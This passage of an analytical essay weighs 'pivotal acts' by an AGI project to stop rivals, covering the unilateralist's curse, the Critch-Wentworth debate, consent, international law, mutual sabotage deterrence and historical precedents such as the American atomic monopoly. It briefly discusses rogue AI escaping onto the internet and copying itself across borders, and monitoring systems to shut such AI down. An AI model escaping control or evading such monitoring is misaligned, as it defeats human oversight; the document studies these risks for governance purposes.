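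The effect on a pivotal act depends on who can authorise it. The table repeats the example with five projects and adds a case in which the errors of any two projects have an illustrative correlation of 0.5.

| Who can authorise the act | Harmful act happens, independent errors | Harmful act happens, correlated errors | Needed act happens, independent errors | Needed act happens, correlated errors |
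|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one project | 58% | 41% | almost 100% | 99% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 11% | 97% | 89% |
| All five together | under 0.1% | 1% | 42% | 59% |

Correlated errors make a lone optimist less likely, which weakens the curse, but they also make a vote less able to correct a mistake. If everyone's errors were identical, the harmful act would happen 16% of the time under every rule. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that majorities still do better than individuals if the correlation stays below certain limits. But *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that a vote can do worse than a single judge if everyone shares the same bias. If five AGI companies all overestimated how well they could align an AI, voting would not correct the mistake.

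The projects probably don't have the same goals either. In the model, the act is worth the same whoever carries it out, but an AGI company may think a pivotal act would be good if it carried it out and terrible if a competitor did. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigns for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, argues that people generally tend to overrate their own ideas. It also argues that those who make more errors or tolerate more risk will act alone more often, and that the error-prone will probably also carry out the action badly. So the project that carried out a pivotal act would probably be a worse-than-average judge of whether to do it.

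Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models another way in which good intentions go wrong. Two projects race to launch an AGI, and the loser gets nothing. If both are equally careful, a catastrophe would hit them equally hard whichever one launched, so the size of the catastrophe drops out of the comparison between going first and going second. If a project believes that it is the more careful one, it has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It will launch once the value of AGI exceeds

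[I − D(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self,

where I is the cost of launching, D is the harm a catastrophe would do, and each π is the chance that the project's AGI would be safe. For example, if the cost is 10 and both projects have a 50% chance of being safe, a project will launch when AGI is worth 20. If it thinks its rival has only a 40% chance and a catastrophe would cost 50, it will launch when AGI is worth just 10. If a catastrophe would cost 100, it will launch however little AGI is worth. The more it fears a catastrophe, the sooner it launches.

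Tan calls this a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but a project can make this mistake without any random error, simply by believing that it is more careful than its rival. Both projects can believe this at once, and at least one must be wrong. Tan finds the same kind of reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each justified competing by pointing to rivals they trust less.

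### The harm done by planning it

A project would have to start preparing for a pivotal act long before it could carry one out. Critch argues in *Pivotal Act Intentions* that this preparation is already dangerous. A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force needs employees who can at least tolerate treating the rest of the world as adversaries. These employees will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the company grows, they may distrust colleagues who sound too conventional, fearing that those colleagues will betray the plan. If the company builds a very powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. The plan therefore tends to attract people who will take risks when caution matters most.

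The intention to carry out a pivotal act is hard to hide, because people change jobs. Rival companies that learned of the plan would expect somebody to break into their computers or destroy their hardware, and might fear being hurt if the sabotage went wrong. They would have more reason to finish their own AI first and less reason to spend time on making it safe. Critch also complained about people who half-joke that an AI company should melt all the chip factories, since outsiders can't tell whether they mean it.

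Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets careless projects continue, one of them probably will. But he denies that the first company to build a safe AGI must therefore attack the others. He expects the company to develop surprising abilities well before it builds a safe AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and they can help bring in regulation. He also thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AGI companies planning to do this themselves. He therefore prefers a pivotal process shared among many institutions.

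John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that governments had failed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. He thought AI would be harder to ban because the danger is less obvious and there is much more money to be made. He argued that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting governments to act together. He estimated that one actor was more likely to succeed by "multiple orders of magnitude", or at least a hundred times, even after allowing for how rivals would react.

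To illustrate this, he imagined a laboratory that makes a harmless virus which spreads from person to person and leaves everyone immune to a dangerous one. The science may be difficult, but the laboratory needs nobody's agreement, whereas a ban on dangerous research needs the agreement of every government that might allow such research.

The analogy shows why a single actor is attractive, but it leaves out two features that worry critics. The virus doesn't threaten other laboratories, so they have no reason to race against it. The plan also depends on the scientists being right that the virus is harmless. If many laboratories could release such a virus, the one that did would probably be the one that most underestimated the danger.

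Critch answered that Wentworth was still treating the act as if it came out of nowhere, and that nobody could build a project able to carry it out without frightening other laboratories and institutions. Wentworth had said that his estimate allowed for this, so they disagreed about how large the effect would be. Wentworth gave no calculation for his hundredfold difference, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* suggests that it may be too large, since a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. He later conceded that he should lose "at least some Bayes points", meaning that his prediction had done worse than expected.

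### Would rivals race anyway?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used a simple game to support Critch's worry, and it helps show when a plan for a pivotal act makes a race worse. Suppose there are two equally good projects. A project gets 1 if it is the first to build a safe AGI, 0.5 if the other project is the first to build one, and −1 if there is a catastrophe. If neither builds an AGI, both get 0. Each AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe.

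If the winner will shut the loser down, only one AGI ever gets built. A project that expects its rival to race has an even chance of being first if it races too, so it gets an average of 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 = −0.3. If it stays out, it gets an average of 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4. Each project therefore races if it expects the other to, even though both would be better off if neither did.

If neither project would shut the other down, a race produces two AGIs, and both must be safe. Joining the race is then worth 0.16 × 0.75 − 0.84 = −0.72, so a project does better to stay out. Starting a race alone is worth −0.2, so neither project has a reason to start. In this example, only the plan for a pivotal act makes racing worthwhile.

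If the projects face a 10% risk instead, both will race whether or not anyone plans a pivotal act. Without the act, two AGIs are built, with a 19% chance that at least one is disastrous. With the act, only one is built, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. So Critch's argument is strongest if fear of rivals drives projects to race, and Wentworth's is strongest if they would race anyway. Most AI companies already have commercial reasons to race, which supports Wentworth. But the game leaves out that frightened projects might cut their safety work, which would raise the risk from the one AGI that got built.

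### Acting only if the chance arises

The blogger Scott Alexander took a middle view in response to *Pivotal Act Intentions*. He agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act is not necessarily a good idea. But he thought that a project that unexpectedly found itself able to build an AI that could destroy all competing projects should perhaps do it. The project would then know that such an AI was already possible, that others would probably be close behind, and that existing regulation was too weak, since it hadn't stopped this project. He didn't think such a norm would speed up the race, because good people would be happy for any other good team to act and so wouldn't need to race one another, and bad people would ignore norms anyway.

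Another commenter wanted AGI companies to consider the option earlier and more seriously, arguing that ruling it out in advance would mean giving up on every future in which the first AGIs are very powerful.

Alexander's view avoids the worst effects on a company's hiring and culture, but it depends on projects recognising one another as good. If they can't, a widely known norm that good projects should act when they can will have much the same effect as a plan to act. Most companies consider themselves good, so their rivals will expect them to attack.

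Alexander also asked whether there was reason to think that teams would be systematically biased when they weighed the risk that their own AI was unaligned against the risk of waiting. The curse provides one even if each team is unbiased, because the team that acts is selected for judging that it should. The size of the effect depends on how many others have already had the chance to act. Suppose the act is equally likely to be needed or harmful, and four projects could each carry it out, each judging independently with 84% reliability. If three have looked at the evidence and declined, and the fourth's own evidence favours acting, the chance that the act is needed is only about 3%.

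If the project is the first able to carry out the act, no one else has declined to do it, so this reasoning gives the project no cause for doubt. Some defenders add that a team able to align an AGI would have shown unusual competence and good sense. But the first team to reach AGI may have got there by spending less time on safety, and skill at aligning an AI is little evidence of skill at predicting what other companies and governments will do.

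### When waiting is irreversible too

Bostrom and colleagues think the unilateralist's curse is worse for actions that nobody can undo. This suggests that a project that is unsure whether to act should wait, since it could still act later but couldn't restore governments' trust or a destroyed industry. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* points out that this reasoning depends on a similar action still being available later, with similar benefits and no more harm. On Yudkowsky's account, it may not be, because a rival's unaligned AGI would permanently remove the chance to act.

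This doesn't remove the curse, because the projects disagree about whether waiting would be fatal. If it would be, the act has a large positive value, and letting the most optimistic project carry it out does no harm. But the project that acts will tend to be the one with the most alarming view of its rivals, and it usually knows less about them than about itself.

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He might still have been right to speak, given what he knew in 1939, but he acted on a fear about a rival that he couldn't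 check.

A project facing a deadline may still have time to consult others. Suppose again that needed and harmful acts are equally likely and equally important. The project can act on its own estimate now, or spend a month pooling its estimate with those of four others. Pooling is worth the delay unless there is more than about a 30% chance that the opportunity disappears during that month. If the five further actors that Yudkowsky expected within two years of the first arrived at random over that period, the chance of at least one arriving in a given month would be about 19%, and the newcomer would still have to launch something fatal. By these figures the project should consult the others, unless they share most of its errors or consulting them would provoke an attack.

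A project that was afraid to consult its rivals could still have independent people look for mistakes in its reasoning. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* supposes that ten organisations each have a 10% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful action, which leaves a 35% chance that none of them takes it. If scrutiny by their own staff and by outsiders cut each organisation's error rate to 3%, the chance that none takes it would rise to 74%. The reviewers would need to see the project's evidence about both its rivals and its own AGI, and they would need the power to delay the act.

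## Would approval by a government or a coalition make the act legitimate?

An actor that wanted outsiders to check its judgement could ask one or more governments for permission. This would partly answer the complaint about consent. The extent would depend on whom those governments represented and whether they could still withdraw their approval once the actor had used its AGI.

### Legality and legitimacy

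An act is legal if the law permits it, and legitimate if whoever carries it out has a right to impose it on the people it affects. Acts often have one quality without the other. In 1999 the nineteen members of NATO bombed Yugoslavia, without authorisation from the United Nations, to stop attacks on civilians in Kosovo. An independent commission later concluded that the bombing had been illegal but legitimate. South Africa's apartheid laws were legal, since parliament passed them by the proper procedure, but they lacked legitimacy because the black majority had no vote in parliamentary elections.

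A government's approval could make a pivotal act lawful in its own country but leave it unlawful everywhere else. Even if the act were lawful everywhere, most of the people it bound might not have agreed to it.

### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. Bombing a foreign chip factory would break this rule, and many governments think a cyberattack would too if it did similar physical damage. The Charter allows two exceptions. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council may also authorise force against a threat to peace. This requires nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

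Training an AI is not an armed attack, so the legal question is how early a state may act against a danger it foresees. A traditional test, which dates from a dispute over a steamship that British forces burned in 1837, lets a state strike first only if the need is immediate and leaves no time for deliberation. Some lawyers think the attack must already have begun. In 2002 the United States claimed a much wider right to act against threats before they were fully formed. Few governments accepted this, and in 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general advised anyone with a good case for preventive force to take it to the Security Council.

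Defenders of a pivotal act could fairly object that nobody wrote these rules with human extinction in mind. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. But the court was considering self-defence, where somebody else has attacked. States can sometimes plead necessity when they break a rule to avert a grave and imminent danger, but that plea does not excuse aggression. Any government with a frightening forecast could also invoke an exception for extinction, and the most frightened governments would be the most likely to do so.

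### No approval

If a company acts without asking anyone, only its decision-makers and any employees who knew of the plan have consented. The company has overridden the citizens of its own country, just as it has overridden foreigners.

Article 2(4) binds states, so the company would mainly be breaking national laws against hacking and destroying property. But a state is responsible for what a private group does if it directs the group or adopts the group's conduct afterwards. It must also not knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other states. A government that learned of the plan would therefore have to stop the company or share the blame.

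At present, governments can stop a company quite easily. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and the company disabled both models for every customer because it had no other way to be sure of complying. Anthropic believed that the government had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

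Anthropic obeyed an order it thought mistaken. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns.

A government therefore does not need an AGI to make a company withdraw an AI product released to hundreds of millions of people. This counts against the view that law is always too slow to matter. But the order restricted access to finished models and did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones, which a pivotal act has to prevent. The order also worked because Anthropic was within reach of American law. A company might not obey if its AGI could protect it from its own government, and it would need such an AGI to carry out a pivotal act without approval.

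### The complaint against the developers

Some critics direct the complaint about consent at the companies building AGI. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses them of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, as saying that if he weren't involved he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him.

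The complaint has become harder to dismiss because people inside the companies agree about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports this and the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, who accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. If Hubinger is right, the companies are exposing eight billion people to a serious risk of death that hardly any of them agreed to take.

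A defender of the pivotal act can use this to argue that the act would stop an imposition rather than be one. A passer-by who takes the keys from a drunk bus driver does not need the driver's consent, and probably not the passengers' either. That seems right about taking the keys. But the passengers have not agreed to let the passer-by keep the bus and decide who may drive from then on, and a ban that lasts for decades is closer to keeping the bus.

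The comparison is also too favorable to the likely actor. The company best placed to carry out a pivotal act would probably be one that had raced to build AGI, so it would have imposed first the risk and then the ban without asking anyone.

The developers do at least work under laws that a legislature can change. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against superintelligence, calls for a law prohibiting it in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). The public's lack of consent is a good reason for such a law, but it supports a private pivotal act only if no government will legislate in time.

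### Approval by one government

If the United States approved the act or carried it out itself, and its institutions made the decision properly, Americans would have consented in the indirect way that voters consent to a vaccine mandate. But Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population.

Approval by the US government might be enough to make the act legitimate within the United States. If Congress banned AGI projects and the police closed the American ones, that would be ordinary law-making, and most people would not call it seizing control. But a Chinese or French laboratory would no more have consented to an attack by the US government than to one by a company in California, and might find the government's attack more frightening because the government has an army. Such an attack would also normally be illegal under the UN Charter, even if American law allowed it.

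Approval by a company's own government can also confer less legitimacy than it seems to. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced AI models. The order disclaimed any power to require licences. The restrictions on Anthropic followed ten days later. Two weeks after that, OpenAI, at the government's request, released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. It released the model widely once the government had agreed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the result in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

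The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but it concedes that another president might have taken similar action against Anthropic's models, perhaps legitimately. It objects mainly to the lack of published criteria, which it argues could let an administration secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argued in June that the government could not lawfully require licences unless it invoked an existing statute or Congress passed a new one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order was partly revenge in a quarrel over how the military could use Anthropic's models.

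The public still could not read the framework in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know, among other things, whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued to get information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

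A pivotal act would probably need even more secrecy than the release of a chatbot. If a president approved one through a similar process, Americans might learn of the decision only after the attack, without having consented to it through Congress or the courts. Anthropic made a similar point about its own case, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanting a statute to set out a fair and transparent procedure.

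Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a better process, in which the US government would run a single AGI project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over the training of new models. Technical staff could stop work in an emergency, and dissenters could stay anonymous while a representative argued their case. These measures would make the project much more accountable to Americans.

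Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that approval by a government or coalition does little for anyone outside it. She wants the project to plan a use of its advantage that is non-violent, leaves its adversaries their sovereignty and does not provoke them to retaliate. She warns that this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy first. A pivotal act without the target's agreement would almost certainly fail her three conditions.

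A single government can also refuse to act. By September 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking for someone to impose restraint on the whole field. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, replied to such calls that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The calls deserve some scepticism, since technology companies have often asked for regulation in public and lobbied against it in private. But if both sides mean what they say, the US government can slow its own companies but will not do so until somebody slows the foreign ones.

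### Governments that threaten one another

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the great powers deter one another by threatening sabotage, which would not need common approval. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

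A state that felt threatened would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and as a last resort could strike its rival's data centres. States would tell each other which actions they would respond to, avoid fortifying their projects, and over time let each other verify what they were doing. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

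The scheme would leave the great powers independent, but none of them would have consented to the threats. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, analysts at the think tank RAND, called the threats "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the coercion lies in the bid for dominance, and that sabotaging it is self-defence.

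The answer is morally plausible but legally weak. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as force, and a rival's research project is not an armed attack just because it is dangerous. Spying and minor disruption may fall below the threshold of force, but bombing a data centre does not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right about what governments will come to accept, but that doesn't show that governments accept it now.

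Their argument also creates a problem for the pivotal act. In their view, Russia could not rely on American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes, and even allies would be right to worry about a state that let AI systems design their own successors. A project preparing a pivotal act would look exactly like a bid for dominance, so if sabotage is self-defence, rivals would be entitled to sabotage the project before it could carry out the act.

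Critics doubt the scheme would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare it with nuclear deterrence. Everybody recognises a missile launch, but AI improves in small steps, so there may never be an obvious moment to respond. A project can hide or spread out its computers, and an attack on a data centre may only delay the work. The attacker would also risk escalation, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the scheme assumes.

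Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the scheme is a threat to pre-empt, and that their critics are judging it as a threat to retaliate. They argue that a state doesn't need to survive a first strike to disable a data centre, and that the threat can work even if nobody can prove afterwards who carried it out. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice. This reply deals well with the comparison to nuclear retaliation, but less well with the missing red line. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and it is hard to say when such interns would become a recursion that justified an attack.

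Even if it worked, the scheme would protect only countries strong enough to take part. The United States or China might sabotage a Brazilian project, but Brazil probably could not stop theirs. Wildeford and Delaney add that the scheme would lock in the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic.

Two of the three RAND analysts have also helped develop approaches that rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends restraint and reassurance on both sides. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, to deter conflict over AGI without disrupting its own progress. A country can make its own industry resilient without overriding anyone, so consent is hardly an issue. But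 this strategy would not protect a country from a rival's AGI that is unaligned and kills everyone.

### Approval by a coalition

A coalition represents more people than one government does, but its size matters less than whether it includes the countries it means to stop. Nineteen governments approved the bombing of Yugoslavia without Yugoslavia's consent. An attack on Chinese AI projects by the United States and its allies would lack China's consent just as much as an attack by the United States alone.

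A coalition of the United States and China would be very different, because the governments with the most advanced projects would be restraining themselves. They would mainly be overriding smaller countries that wanted to build AGI. About 79% of the world's population would still be outside the coalition. An outsider might reasonably welcome the ban and still object that the two strongest powers had agreed to limit everyone else.

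A coalition's approval would not make the act legal either. The UN Charter requires regional organisations to get the Security Council's authorisation before taking enforcement action, and a group of states cannot give itself a right that none of its members has.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to fill this gap in a 2004 article on preventive force, meaning force against a danger that is not yet imminent. They thought that a complete ban was too strict, because waiting can allow mass killing, but that states could not be trusted to judge their own cases. A state that wanted to act would have to present its evidence to the Security Council beforehand and accept a review by an impartial body afterwards. The state would face penalties if the review found that its evidence had been bad, and so would states that had blocked a justified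 action. If the Council failed to do its job, a coalition of democratic states could consider the case.

This is much more attractive than letting the actor decide, because it gives both those who want to act and those who don't a reason to be honest. But it would be hard to apply to a pivotal act, both before and after. Beforehand, the actor would have to show its evidence to a Council that includes its rivals, who could then race ahead or attack. Afterwards, somebody would have to be strong enough to penalise an actor that had just defeated every government that resisted it.

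The review would also have less evidence to examine. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors could search the country for weapons of mass destruction and report that there were no stockpiles. Reviewers of a pivotal act could find out how close a rival had been to finishing its AGI, but they could hardly test the actor's most important claim, that the AGI would have been unaligned, because the act would have prevented anyone from building it.

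Those difficulties are smallest if the coalition approves the act before any member has an AGI and keeps control of it throughout. If the actor consulted the coalition only after building an AGI, the governments might approve because they were afraid to refuse, in which case even a signed agreement would be submission.

### Approval by a near-universal body

The Security Council could make the act legal almost everywhere, because all 193 members of the United Nations have agreed to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it used this power to order every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. It could similarly forbid AGI projects and authorise force against anyone who continued them.

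Approval by the UN Security Council would settle whether the act was legal, but leave largely open whether the world had consented to it. In 2004 the Council's fifteen members made a rule for all other countries, and several states complained that the Council was acting as a world parliament. The five permanent members can veto any measure against themselves, yet they have only about a quarter of the world's people. Since the United States and China are the leading AI powers, the Council could ban AGI only if both agreed, and it might then apply the ban more strictly to other countries.

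The General Assembly is broader, with one vote for each state, but it can only recommend force. Its votes do not measure popular support very well either. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and many governments that vote there were never freely elected.

In 2006, Buchanan and Keohane asked what gives a global institution the right to rule. They argued that the consent of states is not enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states are often in no position to refuse. A worldwide democracy would be better but is not available, so they proposed a more modest standard. An institution must avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and keep to its own stated rules and purposes. Democratic states must continue to consent to it, and outsiders must be able to examine what it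 does and dispute the terms on which it is accountable.

The American framework of 2026 does badly by this standard, though it was not a global institution. The government said it had no power to license models and then decided when companies could release them, so its conduct didn't match its stated rules. Outsiders also could not examine the rules, because they had not seen them.

An international agency that enforced a ban on AGI could do much better. If the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes, the agency would provide an enormous benefit that no state could provide alone. It could publish its rules, admit outside experts and let countries appeal. Buchanan and Keohane do not require an institution to be perfectly just, so some inequality between members would not disqualify it. The hardest condition to meet is probably the *continuing* consent of democracies. If voters in several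 large democracies turned against the ban, the agency would have to change it or lose some of its legitimacy, no matter how dangerous its experts still thought AGI was.

If a body approves a pivotal act but can neither dismiss the company or state that carries it out nor switch off the AGI, it can't withdraw its consent. Universal approval would therefore remove most of the override but leave the actor nearly as unaccountable as before, unless the approving body also controlled the AGI. Even then, people in countries that voted against the ban, or whose rulers never asked them, could fairly say that others had imposed it on them.

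### Many institutions and no single actor

In Critch's pivotal process, by contrast, institutions each approve and carry out their own part of the change. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he imagines an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure, and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses would shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would design the emitters and install them in different countries.

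Critch prefers the process for two reasons. It can happen piece by piece, so a mistake does not change the whole world at once. It also avoids the alarm among rivals and the hiring problems that he expects planning a pivotal act to cause. He admits that the coordination would be very hard, and he does not predict that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded gentler only because it was vague about the worldwide monitoring it needed and the violence that countries refusing it would suffer. He asked whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things were scary. He argued that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less scary until Critch described it just as precisely.

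One reader thought that an emitter of this kind would need an explosive charge, so it would be much like a missile that destroys electronics. The reader asked whether a system in the United States would fire if it located a rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would mistake ordinary software for a rogue AI. Another reader argued that anything able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, frequently updated software, which a clever enough AI could hack.

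Yudkowsky is right that the finished system would need monitoring and, for countries that held out, coercion. It might be more intrusive in scope than destroying chips, since it would cover every connected device. But he doesn't discuss how the process would change approval. In the version with many institutions, France would have agreed to the emitters on its soil and could take them down. A country that joined would not have been overridden, and no single body could turn the whole network against it without the others' help.

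That advantage lasts only while the parts stay separate. To shut down a rogue AI that copied itself across borders in seconds, the emitters would have to respond to one signal, and governments would have no time to approve each use. Whoever wrote the software that sent the signal would then hold much of the power that Critch wanted to divide.

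## How does a pivotal act compare with earlier unilateral uses of power?

Nobody has carried out a pivotal act, but states have sometimes tried, or had the chance, to unilaterally stop other states from doing one particular thing. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Britain spent sixty years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. None of these states came to rule the world, which supports the case for pivotal acts, though the reasons they didn't are less favorable to that case.

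### The American atomic monopoly

After the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell made an argument much like the one for a pivotal act. He thought that once several countries had atomic bombs, they would eventually fight a war that ruined civilisation. He therefore argued that, while only the United States had the bomb, the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

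People have often accused Bertrand Russell of wanting to bomb Moscow. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war outright from recommending a threat of war, and separates threats Russell expected to work from those he did not. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly recommended a threat that he thought would probably succeed. He became less hopeful in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia. In a private letter that May, he still supported the threat but wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Perkins finds no call for immediate, unconditional war, and quotes a 1945 letter in which Russell said that an American war to found a world empire could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

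Russell's demand was fairly narrow. The Soviet Union would have lost the right to arm itself and make war, but it could have remained socialist. Douglas Lackey, another Russell scholar, thought an ultimatum demanding so much sovereignty hardly differed from a call for war. Perkins replies that Lackey exaggerates the demand, since losing control of your weapons is much better than losing a nuclear war. Both have a point. LessWrong users later disagreed similarly over whether forcing a single policy on governments counts as taking over the world. A disarmed Soviet Union could have stayed socialist only as long as the armed alliance allowed it.

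Russell set no date for the end of the alliance's dominance either. In November 1948 he said that the West must impose itself on the whole world and remain uniquely powerful until people had been "educated into a unified sanity". Perkins thinks he probably meant a display of strength and a long programme of persuasion, without a war. Even so, the West would have decided when people were educated enough for its dominance to end.

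The American government first made an offer to the United Nations. In June 1946 its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. Inspectors would be free to go anywhere, and no country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the controls were working.

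The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. It would have had to open its mines and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Even if the Americans later gave up their bombs, they would still know how to make more, and in a war they could seize any of the authority's plants on American soil. Soviet leaders also expected America's friends to outvote them on the authority, and they did not want foreign inspectors travelling around a secretive country. They proposed instead that everyone destroy their bombs first and agree on controls later. The Americans rejected this because they could not have checked that the Soviet Union was complying. The plan had effectively failed by the end of 1946.

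Each side wanted the other to become vulnerable first. A government facing an actor with the only AGI would also worry about becoming vulnerable first, even if the actor sincerely promised to hand its AGI to an international body.

The atomic monopoly gave the United States little influence over the Soviet Union, which rejected the Baruch Plan, tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The Americans and British flew in food and coal. The United States also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they had not been fitted to carry atomic bombs. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

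The United States may have held back because it had too few bombs rather than out of restraint. By declassified American figures, it had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers considered a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army out of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed about 27 million of its people. So the United States probably could not have carried out Russell's threat without intolerable losses, especially to its European allies.

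The United States also showed some restraint. Perkins mentions secret Pentagon plans for surprise nuclear attacks, though military staffs draw up plans for many wars that no government decides to fight. President Truman chose the Berlin airlift over war in 1948 and publicly rejected preventive war in 1950. But those wars would have been destructive and uncertain, so his decisions don't show that a government would turn down an easy and certain victory. A pivotal act assumes an actor who has an option much closer to that kind of victory.

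On the five tests, the American nuclear monopoly looks very little like a seizure of control. It overrode no Soviet decision and lasted four years. Truman had to win an election in 1948, and the Soviet army could have punished an attack by marching west. The monopoly does worst on consent, because no other country had agreed to it. A 1946 American law stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, and Britain then built its own. Russell's proposed ultimatum would have done far worse on override and, if it had succeeded, on duration.

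In 1948 Russell saw three options: a small war soon, a terrible war later, or submission. As Perkins points out, he underestimated a fourth, peaceful coexistence, which he came to support once the Soviet Union had the bomb. This is probably the best historical warning against acting out of fear that the chance will soon be gone. Defenders of pivotal acts can answer that coexistence worked because Soviet leaders wanted to live and could be frightened, whereas on Yudkowsky's account an unaligned AGI would not be deterred by anything its victims could do. That difference is real if Yudkowsky's account is right, but Russell was also confident that his forecast left only three choices.

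### Suppressing the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the best precedent for the minimalist defence, because one country spent decades enforcing one prohibition on others, some of which had not accepted it. After Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807, Britain tried to stop all other countries' trade too. At the time of the ban, British ships were carrying about half of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic.

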